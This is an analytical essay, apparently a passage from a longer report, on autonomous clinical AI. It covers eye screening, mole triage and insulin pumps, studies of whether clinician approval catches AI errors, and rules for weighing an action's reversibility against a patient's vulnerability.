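AI systems have been reading medical images autonomously for longer. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Treatment can usually prevent further loss of sight but often cannot restore sight already lost. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), the first device it allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image.

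A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs both eyes. If the software finds more than mild disease, the patient should see an eye specialist. Otherwise, the patient should come back in 12 months. The software does not prescribe or treat. Its autonomy lies in the negative result, because no specialist will look at that patient's eyes for a year.

In the main trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites. They compared the software's results with an independent reading centre's grading of more detailed images of the same eyes. Among the 819 people with complete results, the software detected 173 of 198 cases of more than mild disease (87%), missing 25, and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 people (90%). Several of the researchers had financial ties to the company, but the FDA reviewed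 the trial design and the reading centre did not see the software's results.

Retinopathy usually progresses slowly enough for the next annual screening to catch a missed case in time. But in its 2018 announcement, the FDA said pregnant women should not use the device because retinopathy can progress very rapidly in pregnancy and the device is not meant to assess rapidly progressing disease. This reason is very close to saying that there would be too little time to correct an error, and it does not imply anything about pregnant women's judgement.

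The other medical exclusions from LumineticsCore screening cover people with blurred vision, floaters or known retinopathy, because they need a specialist whatever the software finds.

The minimum age of 22 has less to do with danger than with US device law, which treats people under 22 as children, and the main trial, which recruited only people aged 22 and over. Later evidence suggests that the limit could keep younger people from a useful test. In a 2024 trial in *Nature Communications*, Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes to an AI eye examination at their clinic or a referral to a specialist. All 81 in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 22% of the others within six months. The trial measured attendance and follow-up but did not measure vision loss.

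After LumineticsCore, the FDA authorised competing systems such as EyeArt and AEYE-DS. US clinics have had a billing code for autonomous eye examinations since 2021.

### Clearing suspicious moles

British hospitals use a similar arrangement for skin cancer. General practitioners refer people with suspicious moles for urgent assessment, and most turn out not to have cancer. A health worker photographs the mole through a magnifying lens, and DERM, a system from Skin Analytics, estimates whether the mole is dangerous. At first a dermatologist checked every mole that DERM judged harmless. Some hospitals, including Chelsea and Westminster in London, have since let DERM clear patients with these moles without that check.

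The main evidence from routine use is a 2023 study in *Frontiers in Medicine* by Thomas and colleagues, some of whom worked for the company. They analysed about 14,500 cases from two English hospital trusts, with confirmed outcomes for 8,571 moles and other lesions. DERM flagged 96.0 to 97.6% of cancers. Its later version correctly recognised 70 to 73% of harmless lesions, compared with 41 to 49% for the earlier version. Between 15 and 31% of cases were eligible for discharge.

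At those rates DERM would miss between 24 and 40 of every 1,000 cancers. Most skin cancers grow slowly, but a missed melanoma can spread and kill. Patients may return if a mole changes, though someone who has just been told it is harmless may wait longer.

Like LumineticsCore and the tuberculosis software, DERM has the most autonomy over negative results, where errors are hardest to notice. On reversibility alone, a human should check those results first. But the software saves dermatologists' time by clearing harmless moles, and checking each one would use up much of the time saved. To compensate, the company sets the software to flag too many moles, which prevents many missed cancers but leads to more unnecessary appointments.

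DERM is for adults, and it cannot assess lesions that the camera does not capture well, such as those under a nail or on scarred skin. These limits match the conditions in which researchers tested it. In May 2025 NICE, the UK's health guidance body, said the National Health Service could use DERM for three years while hospitals gathered more evidence, including on people with black or brown skin. Evidence for that group is scarce, partly because skin cancer is rarer in it. The AI may make more errors on these patients, which could make them more vulnerable, but NICE asked for more data and did not exclude them.

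Skin Analytics also received a European class III certificate for DERM in 2025. Irreversible harm is one of the grounds for that class, so reversibility affected how strictly assessors examined DERM, but they still certified it for use without a dermatologist.

### Insulin pumps that set their own doses

Automated insulin delivery is the most autonomous treatment in common use. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes, and software adjusts the flow of insulin from a pump. No clinician could approve 288 decisions a day for each patient, so the burden of prior approval would be prohibitive in the expected-harm comparison.

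Most of these systems use conventional control algorithms, not machine learning. Tandem's Control-IQ, for example, uses a mathematical model of how glucose responds to insulin to predict glucose 30 minutes ahead, then raises, lowers or stops insulin delivery. It can also give a partial correction dose up to once an hour. The patient still has to enter meals, and a clinician sets the initial doses.

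Insulin has one of the shortest correction windows of any drug, so a rule based on the drug alone would forbid a system from adjusting it without a clinician. But Control-IQ makes many small changes and checks the result of each within minutes, which is safer than giving one large dose. If it gives slightly too much, it can reduce the flow before the patient's glucose becomes dangerously low, and an alarm sounds if that fails. A large error would still be serious because the system cannot remove insulin already in the body.

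Brown and colleagues tested Control-IQ in a six-month trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (2019). They randomly assigned 112 people aged 14 and over with type 1 diabetes to the automated system and 56 to a pump and sensor that they controlled themselves. Time in the healthy glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with automation and stayed at 59% without it. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

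In its 2020 US instructions, Tandem told children under six, people who weighed less than 25 kg and people who needed less than 10 units of insulin a day not to use the system. It gave a technical reason, that the algorithm needed those minimum values to work safely. Tandem also told pregnant women, people on dialysis and critically ill patients not to use the system, because nobody had tested its safety in those groups.

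Researchers then ran the missing trials in young children and pregnant women. In 2023, Wadwa and colleagues tested Control-IQ in a trial of 102 children aged two to five. Time in the target glucose range was about 12 percentage points higher with the system than with standard care, and the FDA has since cleared a version for children from the age of two. That same year, Lee and colleagues tested another system, CamAPS FX, in a trial of 124 pregnant women. Time in the stricter glucose range used in pregnancy was 10.5 points higher than with standard care, and the FDA authorised the system for use in pregnancy in 2024.

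Vulnerability was first a reason to exclude these patients and later a reason to include them. A toddler cannot say that she feels faint, and her parents have to sleep. The alternative to an automated system is a tired adult checking a monitor at 3 a.m., so a system that monitors her continuously has an obvious advantage. Her vulnerability makes her less able to notice an error, but it also makes constant monitoring more valuable to her.

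Software faults remain a danger. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that could drain the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin. By mid-April the FDA had received 224 reports of injury and no reports of death. The fault was not in the dosing algorithm, so a trial that tested only the algorithm's decisions would not have found it.

### Why such systems are still unusual

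These examples are exceptions. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* reports on interviews with 20 people in the United States who develop, install or use healthcare AI, conducted between August and December 2025. It concludes that systems sold as "agentic" work under near-total human oversight in practice. Participants also disagreed about what "agentic" meant, which makes it easier for a company to promise more autonomy than it delivers.

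The interviewees attributed the oversight to safety, regulation and liability. Reversibility may be part of what they mean by safety, but liability is a separate matter. The researchers note that under US malpractice law, a physician can be blamed both for following a harmful AI recommendation and for ignoring a helpful one. A hospital might therefore require a signature so that someone is clearly responsible, even for an action that is easy to undo. In Utah's pilots, every prescription likewise carries a licensed physician's name, even if no physician reads it before the patient takes the drug.

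The study is small and recruited some participants through other participants, which can produce a group with similar views. Only two of the 20 are listed as clinical end users. The interviews took place before Utah's results appeared, and they concerned agents that carry out several steps, not single-purpose devices like LumineticsCore. This difference in the type of system accounts for much of the apparent conflict with the cases above. A system that answers one question about one kind of photograph is much easier to test and to stop than one that can act across a hospital's records.

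The reason for a limit determines what would justify lifting it. If the limit exists for lack of evidence, a trial can be enough, as it was for toddlers on insulin pumps. Retinopathy can progress faster in pregnancy, so lifting the exclusion of pregnant patients would require more frequent screening as well as an accuracy trial. When a regulator gives no reason, as with Nolla's age limit, a company cannot tell whether a trial would be enough.

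| System | What it may do without a clinician | Main limits | Main results | Stated reason for the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 medicines after early review; physicians still approved all renewals in July 2026 | No controlled drugs, injectables, new drugs or dose changes | Physicians agreed with 91% of recommended renewals | Misuse and missing clinical information |
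| Legion Health | Renew some psychiatric medicines after early review | No lithium, valproate or antipsychotics; escalates suicidality, mania and pregnancy | Must reach 98%, then 99% agreement | Need for tests, for some of the drugs |
| Nolla Health | Start acne creams and gels after early review | No oral drugs; adults only; no pregnancy, breastfeeding or severe acne | Company reports over 96% agreement | Low risk; the state also cites reversibility as a general rule |
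| LumineticsCore | Screen for diabetic eye disease and clear patients for a year | Aged 22 and over; no pregnancy, symptoms or known retinopathy | Detected 87% of cases and cleared 90% of other patients | Rapid progression, for pregnancy |
| DERM | Clear harmless moles at some hospitals | Adults; no lesions that it cannot photograph well | Flagged 96.0 to 97.6% of cancers | Mostly the conditions of testing |
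| Control-IQ | Adjust insulin every five minutes | At first, no young children, pregnancy, dialysis or critical illness | 11 points more time in the healthy range | Technical minimums and lack of evidence |

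## Does a clinician's approval catch the errors it is meant to catch?

A clinician who must approve an AI system's actions will catch only some of its errors. In recent experiments, clinicians caught between about a third and about four-fifths of them. The expected-harm comparison is based on an assumed rate of one half (*r* = 0.5). The true rate matters for both criteria because health systems usually require a clinician's approval when they judge an action irreversible or a patient vulnerable.

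### Why clinicians approve errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that researchers first described this bias in aviation. The review also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

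The bias grows as an answer becomes harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. This is a problem when clinicians approve prescriptions, because accepting a dose takes one click, while checking it may mean searching the record for the patient's weight and latest kidney test.

*Alert fatigue* has a different cause. Clinicians see so many unimportant warnings that they stop reading them carefully. In a 2006 review in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were correct, which is how overriding becomes a habit. Requests for approval could have the same effect, since a clinician checking an AI that is right 98% of the time would rarely find anything to correct.

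Loss of skill lowers *r* more slowly. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. If clinicians who approve prescriptions lost skill in the same way, they would disagree with the AI less often, and a regulator who tracked agreement might conclude that the AI had improved.

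### How many errors do clinicians catch?

The most direct evidence comes from trials in which researchers planted errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one such trial, which took place in Pakistan in mid-2025. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases.

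Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. But the second group's figure includes three cases in which the advice was sound. If that group did as well as the first on those three, it got about 62% of the cases with flawed advice right.

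An *r* of 0.62 is probably too generous. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician, and the rest had no error to catch. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. An earlier simulation suggests that it is. *Cognitive reshaping* describes a study in which 223 healthcare professionals were less accurate when the AI was wrong than when they worked without it.

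Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors that an AI made by itself. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them revise. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

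The average doesn't show how the physicians handled the AI's mistakes. By the study's counts, the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of those, an *r* of about 0.34. In 44 of the 92, the physician had also been wrong at first, and the final answer was wrong every time. In the other 48, the physician had been right at first and kept that answer in 31.

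In those 48 decisions, physicians who thought none of the AI's cited sources supported its wrong answer kept their own right answer 23 times out of 25. Those who thought at least one source did support it kept theirs only 8 times out of 23. Showing the evidence for a recommendation is a common proposal for making AI safer. Here it helped physicians accept good advice but also made bad advice more convincing.

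Pharmacists did better at a simpler task. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 pharmacists compared photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected each one, a task closer to approval than open-ended diagnosis is. When an AI advised accepting the wrong drug, pharmacists still rejected it 76.7% of the time if they saw only the AI's verdict, and 83.3% if they also saw how confident it was. Without AI, they rejected wrong drugs 81.2% of the time. But each pharmacist saw only two such AI errors, so the gap between 76.7% and 83.3% amounts to two decisions out of 30.

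Human checking also works well on some written records. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites a study in which human checking reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A wrong word is often visible on the page, but the paper warns that omissions may be harder to find because the reader has to notice that something is missing. Approval may therefore be weakest against omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' study of AI advice.

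Some studies report much smaller problems. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists adopted a harmful AI error in only 0.2% of observations. These percentages are reassuring about the total harm, but they are not estimates of *r* because their denominators include assessments where the AI was right. A low figure may mean only that the AI seldom erred.

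The experiments may also overstate *r*, because errors were common in them. The AI was wrong in half of one group's cases in Pakistan and in 21% of the pharmacists' trials, and the pharmacists' session lasted about an hour. People are more likely to miss things that appear rarely. In a 2005 experiment published in *Nature*, Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to find a target object in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only one image in 100 did. As AI systems improve and their errors become rarer, clinicians may miss a larger share of them.

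A low *r* weakens the case for requiring approval least when errors are hardest to correct. In the earlier example where people correct only 20% of errors in time, approval is worth requiring if clinicians catch at least one error in eight. In the vulnerable patient's case, where people correct 70% of errors, clinicians must catch about a third, which Chanda and colleagues' physicians barely managed. Even when approval is worth requiring, it does not necessarily make an action safe. With an *r* of 0.34, two-thirds of the expected harm from the irreversible action would remain after a clinician had approved it.

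### Clinician, AI or both

Some studies compare clinicians alone, AI alone and the two together. In the first three rows of this table, AI alone did best.

| Study | Measure | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Diagnostic reasoning, median score | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Everett and colleagues | Diagnostic reasoning, mean score | 75% | 87% | 85% if the AI answered first, 82% if second |
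| Chanda and colleagues | Dermatology questions answered correctly | 71% | 88% | 83% |
| *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts* | Explanations that professionals rated 4 or higher for medical validity | 65% | 53% | 85% |

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians, half with access to GPT-4 and half with only their usual resources. The two groups' scores barely differed. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases but tested a system designed to collaborate with clinicians. The system gave its own analysis, compared it with the clinician's and listed where the two disagreed. The 70 clinicians scored well above their unaided level. They still scored below the AI alone, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

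Part of the difference between the two trials probably comes from how clinicians used the AI, and the pattern also depends on whether the clinician or the AI is better at the task. When the AI is much more accurate, it is right in most disagreements, so a clinician who overrules it will usually make things worse. By Chanda and colleagues' count, physicians corrected 31 of the AI's 92 errors but gave wrong final answers to 67 questions that the AI had answered correctly.

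The last row differs from the others. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* concerns explanations of end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. Neither physicians nor the AI clearly did better at this task, and a physician could keep the good parts of a draft and fix the rest. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of many such studies, also found that clinicians with AI did not always outperform AI alone.

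The expected-harm comparison should include in *c* the harm done when a clinician blocks a correct action. In Lester and colleagues' trial, pharmacists working without the AI accepted 94.6% of correctly filled bottles, but only 81.2 to 86.2% when the AI wrongly objected.

The table is still weak evidence for removing the clinician. In the diagnostic trials, the AI worked from complete, prepared written cases, whereas a real patient may leave out the important symptom. The scores also count every error equally, but a clinician who is worse on average might still catch an error that would have killed a patient. Clinicians who only approve proposals may also overrule an AI less often than physicians who have just answered the question themselves.

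### A thousand approvals a day

Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 prescription changes a day and a clinician spends 30 seconds reviewing each. The reviews would take eight hours and 20 minutes without a break. If 2% of the proposals are wrong, the clinician will encounter an error about once every 25 minutes and will have 30 seconds to notice it.

Thirty seconds may be too little for a real check. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note. At that rate, 1,000 approvals would take 75 hours, a full day's work for about nine people.

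Reviewing an AI's work can take longer than doing the work. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes how researchers analyzed 146,000 online conversations between patients and primary care physicians and concluded that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would writing replies themselves. Much of the reviewing may also be pointless. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 professionals at a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts an AI prepared for them. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

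A hospital in this position must either hire more reviewers, let each review become a formality, or review fewer actions. Letting reviews become a formality is the easiest to drift into, because the records will still show that a clinician approved everything.

### Designs that might raise *r*

A common proposal is for clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the AI's, but the evidence for this is mixed. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, cite an experiment in which physicians diagnosed more accurately when they judged first, and another in which veterinary radiologists did worse because they rarely revised their initial decisions. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the order made no clear difference to the overall score, but clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and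 next steps.

Receiving the clinician's answer first can also affect the AI's answer. Everett and colleagues told their system to analyse each case independently. Its list still included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it received the clinician's answer with the case, compared with 3% when it did not. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore record the AI's answer before giving it the clinician's.

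Judging first also saves no labour, because a physician who works out each dose before looking at the proposal has done the whole task. That makes sense for a few difficult decisions but could not work for 1,000 a day.

Warnings about particular answers look promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The light will fail when all the models make the same mistake, and a physician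 who learns to trust a green light could become less careful.

Delay might also help. A clinician could sign a batch of non-urgent orders an hour after first reading them, or the software could briefly withhold the AI's proposal. In a 2021 experiment on nutrition decisions, Buçinca and colleagues tested ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including making them wait for it. Taken together, these methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but people liked them least. The participants were members of the public and did not have to sign anything, so the result is only weak evidence about delayed sign-off in a hospital.

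The best evidence for reviewing selected cases comes from breast screening. A Swedish trial, reported by Hernström and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which software scored the images first. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. The software-assisted approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, with 44% fewer readings. Radiologists also saw the software's marks on suspicious areas, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to better allocation of their time. But the trial shows that human review can be reduced without finding fewer cancers if it is concentrated where it is most useful.

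### Keeping approval for irreversible actions

The Swedish trial selected cases by how likely they were to be cancer. A health system could instead select actions by how hard they are to undo, and give clinicians more time to review each one.

Suppose people correct in time 95% of the errors in 900 of the 1,000 proposals, but only 20% of the errors in the other 100. With the earlier values, requiring approval for all 1,000 prevents about 134 units of harm a day. Requiring it only for those 100 prevents about 80, which is 60% of the benefit for a tenth of the work. If clinicians spent two minutes on each of the 100 instead of 30 seconds, and this raised *r* from 0.5 to 0.8, they would prevent about 128 units in three hours and 20 minutes.

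The figure of 0.8 is an assumption. None of the trials above compared clinicians who approved everything with clinicians who approved only irreversible actions, so they do not show how much *r* would rise, if at all. It might rise because clinicians would have more time, get fewer requests and know that each request was important. That should reduce alert fatigue in particular.

The gain may be smaller for two reasons. Irreversible actions are often the hardest to check, and people defer more to a machine when checking is hard. Errors would also still be rare, because choosing the actions that are hardest to undo reduces the number of requests without making each one more likely to be wrong. Choosing cases where a second AI model disagrees would probably make errors more common among the requests. A hospital could ask for the slowest review when an action is hard to undo and the models also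 disagree.

Whichever design a hospital chooses, it could measure *r* by planting errors, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. The software would have to stop each planted error before it reached a pharmacy. Utah's requirement of 250 physician-approved renewals per class of medicine measures how often physicians agree with the AI rather than *r*, since a physician who approved everything without reading it would agree every time.

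### What patients and professionals say about oversight

*Cautious optimism* (Townsend, Hodge and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 20 people in the UK, 17 of whom identified with at least one minority or marginalised group. The researchers gave them the example of DAISY, a system that questions and measures emergency patients, then suggests possible conditions for a practitioner to approve, amend or reject. Participants were cautiously optimistic about medical AI, but even with an example that required a clinician's approval, all of them worried about some kind of harm, such as worse care, discrimination or a loss of human control over decisions. They thought regulators should have the main responsibility for preventing such harm.

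Professionals worry about the work that oversight creates. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 physicians and nurses in Germany about AI agents. The participants expected less routine paperwork and better coordination, but also more monitoring, checking and handling of exceptions. They distinguished handing over an action from handing over responsibility for it, and they thought that meaningful human control depends on conditions that the employer has to provide.

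Both studies are small, and their participants were volunteers chosen for variety, so neither shows how common these views are. Opinions also can't show whether approval catches errors, though they are relevant to whether clinicians will accept the job. If a hospital asks one physician to approve 1,000 prescriptions a day, she will have about 30 seconds to check each one and will be responsible for about 20 errors among them.

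## What should be done when the two criteria disagree?

Reversibility and vulnerability often support the same answer. Few people would object to an AI system adjusting an otherwise healthy man's blood-pressure tablets, and few would want one to deliver radiotherapy to a child without anyone checking the plan. The criteria disagree when an action is easy to undo but the patient is fragile, or when the action is permanent but the patient is healthy and understands it.

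### The four combinations

Suppose Joan is 86 and frail and lives alone, and an AI system adjusts the dose of her blood-pressure tablets. Tom is 31 and healthy and wants laser eye surgery, which corrects sight by removing tissue from the cornea. An AI system would calculate how much tissue to remove and then start the laser. Tom has read about the risks and accepts them.

The table applies the expected-harm comparison to Joan, Tom and two cases where the criteria agree. The values are illustrative. As before, an error that someone undoes in time does 1 unit of harm, and clinicians catch half the errors in advance.

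| Action and patient | Chance of error (*p*) | Chance of timely correction (*d*) | Harm if uncorrected (*H*) | Approval saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood-pressure dose, healthy man who checks his pressure | 0.02 | 0.95 | 100 | 0.06 |
| Blood-pressure dose, Joan | 0.04 | 0.6 | 200 | 1.6 |
| Laser eye surgery, Tom | 0.02 | 0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Radiotherapy, child with a brain tumour | 0.04 | 0 | 200 | 4.0 |

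A hospital that looked only at reversibility would prioritize approval for Tom's surgery over approval for Joan's dose. With these numbers, approval prevents more harm for Joan, even though a doctor can change her dose at any time and nobody can put back Tom's cornea. But if people corrected more than about three-quarters of the errors in Joan's doses in time, approval would prevent more harm for Tom.

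### How vulnerability makes a dose harder to undo

Approval saves 1.6 units per change to Joan's doses because only 60% of the errors are corrected in time. If that share were 95%, as it is for the healthy man, approval would save only 0.22 units per change. The tablets and the software are the same for both patients, so the difference comes from how quickly harm sets in and whether anyone is there to notice it. Safin and Balta, however, treat reversibility as a property of the action.

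A healthy man who feels dizzy can sit down and phone the clinic, but Joan may fall before she can do either. Sheppard, Koshiaris and colleagues (2026), in *Correction*, revised their earlier estimates from the records of 3.8 million patients. They linked a year of treatment with blood-pressure drugs to 2 extra hospital admissions for falls per 10,000 people in their forties and 38 per 10,000 in their eighties. The figures were 5 for fit patients and 39 for severely frail ones, though that last estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero.

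A drug can harm a larger share of frail people even if they are no more sensitive to it. In *Associations between falls and other serious adverse events and antihypertensive medication*, a study of people with and without dementia, blood pressure drugs raised the relative risk of dangerously low blood pressure by about 51% in people with dementia and 70% in people without it. The absolute increase was still larger in people with dementia because such events were already much more common among them. Both studies looked at ordinary treatment, not wrong doses, so they show who is at greater risk but not how much harm an AI system's errors would do.

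People who live alone have less time to limit the damage after a fall. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people aged over 90 in Cambridge for a year. They were alone for 82% of their 265 falls, and 20 of the 66 people who fell lay on the floor for an hour or more at least once. A long wait on the floor can lead to dehydration, pressure sores and pneumonia. Younger people are at less risk, but the review *Concept of the term long lie* reports that almost half of falls among people over 65 happen when they are alone.

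Low blood sugar is another harm that is easy to reverse only for some patients. In older people it may cause only dizziness or confusion, which others can mistake for ageing, according to *Personalised Approach to the Management of Older People with Type 2 Diabetes*. *Lower rates of hypoglycaemia in older individuals with type 2 diabetes* notes that someone who lives alone may have nobody to help during a severe episode.

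A health system therefore cannot label an action reversible once and apply that label to every patient. It also shouldn't assess *d* for a typical patient and then add a penalty for vulnerability without checking what the penalty is for. If Joan's *d* already reflects that she lives alone, a further penalty for this would count the same danger twice.

### When waiting for approval does more harm

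Approving Joan's dose changes prevents 1.6 units of harm and imposes a burden of 0.2, so it is clearly worthwhile. If the burden were 3, approval would do nearly twice as much harm as it prevented.

A routine delay would not raise the burden of approval that far. Sheppard and colleagues cite an estimate that doctors must treat 38 people in Joan's age group for five years to prevent one major heart attack, stroke or similar event. If that benefit builds up evenly and such an event counts as 200 units, four weeks without treatment adds about 0.08 units to the burden. Joan would have to go untreated for about 16 months before the total exceeded 1.6. Delaying a dose increase should usually do less harm than going without treatment. So for routine changes, poor access to care justifies skipping approval only if the wait is extremely long or no clinician is available.

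Waiting for approval can do more harm when a change is urgent. Suppose Joan also has heart failure and takes a diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid. On a Friday evening, her scales show that she has gained 3 kg in four days, which suggests that fluid is building up. The AI proposes a higher dose, but nobody can approve it until Monday. If the delay causes lasting harm of size 200 in 14 of every 1,000 such patients, it raises the burden by 2.8 units, to 3. Letting the AI act would then be better than waiting, although an on-call pharmacist who could approve the dose within an hour would probably be better still.

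The estimate that doctors must treat 38 people to prevent one major event also makes it harder to say what counts as an error. By Sheppard and colleagues' figures, treating 53 people in their eighties for five years leads to one serious fall. The benefit and the harm are close enough that two good doctors could disagree about raising Joan's dose. Joan may fear a stroke more than a broken hip, or the reverse. Someone needs to ask her which she fears more, whether or not a clinician then approves the dose.

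### What a patient's understanding can change

Tom is a competent adult who may accept a permanent risk, which seems to favour more autonomy for the AI. He can decide that seeing without glasses would be worth dry eyes or glare at night, but his understanding doesn't help him tell whether the software has measured his cornea correctly. If it has missed an early disease that thins the cornea, the operation could permanently damage his sight.

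Consent therefore affects how Tom weighs the harm, but not how likely the error is or whether anyone can undo it. It also counts for little if he does not know that an AI system will make the decision. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* argues that patients may have no recourse if no clinician has reviewed the AI's output.

Approval is also a small burden in Tom's case, because his eyes will be much the same next month and a surgeon has time to check the measurements. The burden is 0.2, well below the saving of 1.0. Tom might prefer to skip the check if it made the operation much more expensive, and a strong believer in patient choice would let him. But the clinic would have to tell him how often surgeons find errors in the AI's plans, which it may not know.

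### Four rules for deciding

Clinics need to choose a rule before a particular case arises. They could follow whichever criterion allows the AI less autonomy, require approval for any irreversible action, weigh the two criteria against each other, or give vulnerable patients extra safeguards while leaving the AI's autonomy unchanged.

**One option is to apply the stricter criterion.** A clinician must then approve any action that is hard to undo or that involves a vulnerable patient. The best argument for this rule is that estimates of *p* and *d* are least reliable for people who rarely appear in trials, so a clinic should not let a reassuring estimate about the action override a known danger to the patient. The rule also leaves developers little room to argue for exemptions.

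The rule assumes that approval is harmless and effective. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argues that clinician approval cannot be relied on as a failsafe, and the experiments on AI errors support this. The rule could make approval even less reliable by requiring it so often. Suppose 30% of a clinic's patients count as vulnerable, 10% of the AI's actions are irreversible, and both reversible and irreversible actions are spread evenly among patients. Then 370 of every 1,000 actions would need approval, compared with 100 if only irreversible actions did. A clinician with 500 minutes to review them would have about 80 seconds per action instead of five minutes.

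**An AI system should never take an irreversible action without approval.** A fixed ban protects against optimistic estimates, and it is consistent with the view that no amount of convenience makes up for losing one's sight. Staff and auditors can also easily check whether the AI has broken it.

But the ban doesn't protect patients from reversible actions, even when nobody is likely to reverse them. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to AI renewals partly because patients who keep refilling a drug without assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment "for months or years". A doctor could change the drug at any point, but only if the patient sees one. The ban also ignores how likely or serious the permanent harm is, so it can restrict an action that risks a faint scar as strictly as one that risks blindness.

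One rule is to **weigh the two criteria against each other**, as the expected-harm comparison does. Only under this rule does the answer for Joan change when the diuretic becomes urgent. The rule also fits what professionals told Mache and colleagues, who found that the acceptability of an AI's autonomy depended on the task, the context and the possible consequences.

The main objection is that a clinic may have to rely on figures from the company that benefits from them. If the company claims that people correct 96% of the errors in Joan's doses, approval appears to save only 0.18 units and the clinic will skip it. If the true figure is 60%, skipping approval loses 1.4 units with every dose change. There is also no agreed method for limiting such claims. According to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, existing frameworks do not clearly define how oversight should increase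 with autonomy.

**The clinic can add safeguards without reducing the AI's autonomy.** It decides what the AI may do based on the action alone, then protects vulnerable patients in other ways, such as a phone call the day after a dose change. Joan then gets her treatment as quickly as everyone else, and she may also be safer than she would be with approval. If the call raised *d* from 0.6 to 0.9, it would prevent about 2.4 units of harm per dose change, compared with 1.6 for approval.

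This rule depends on the clinic providing the safeguards. A manager who needs to cut costs may see the phone calls as optional. But if the AI cannot send a prescription without a clinician's signature, the clinic cannot remove the clinician without stopping the prescriptions. Calls also do not prevent the AI from making errors with frail patients.

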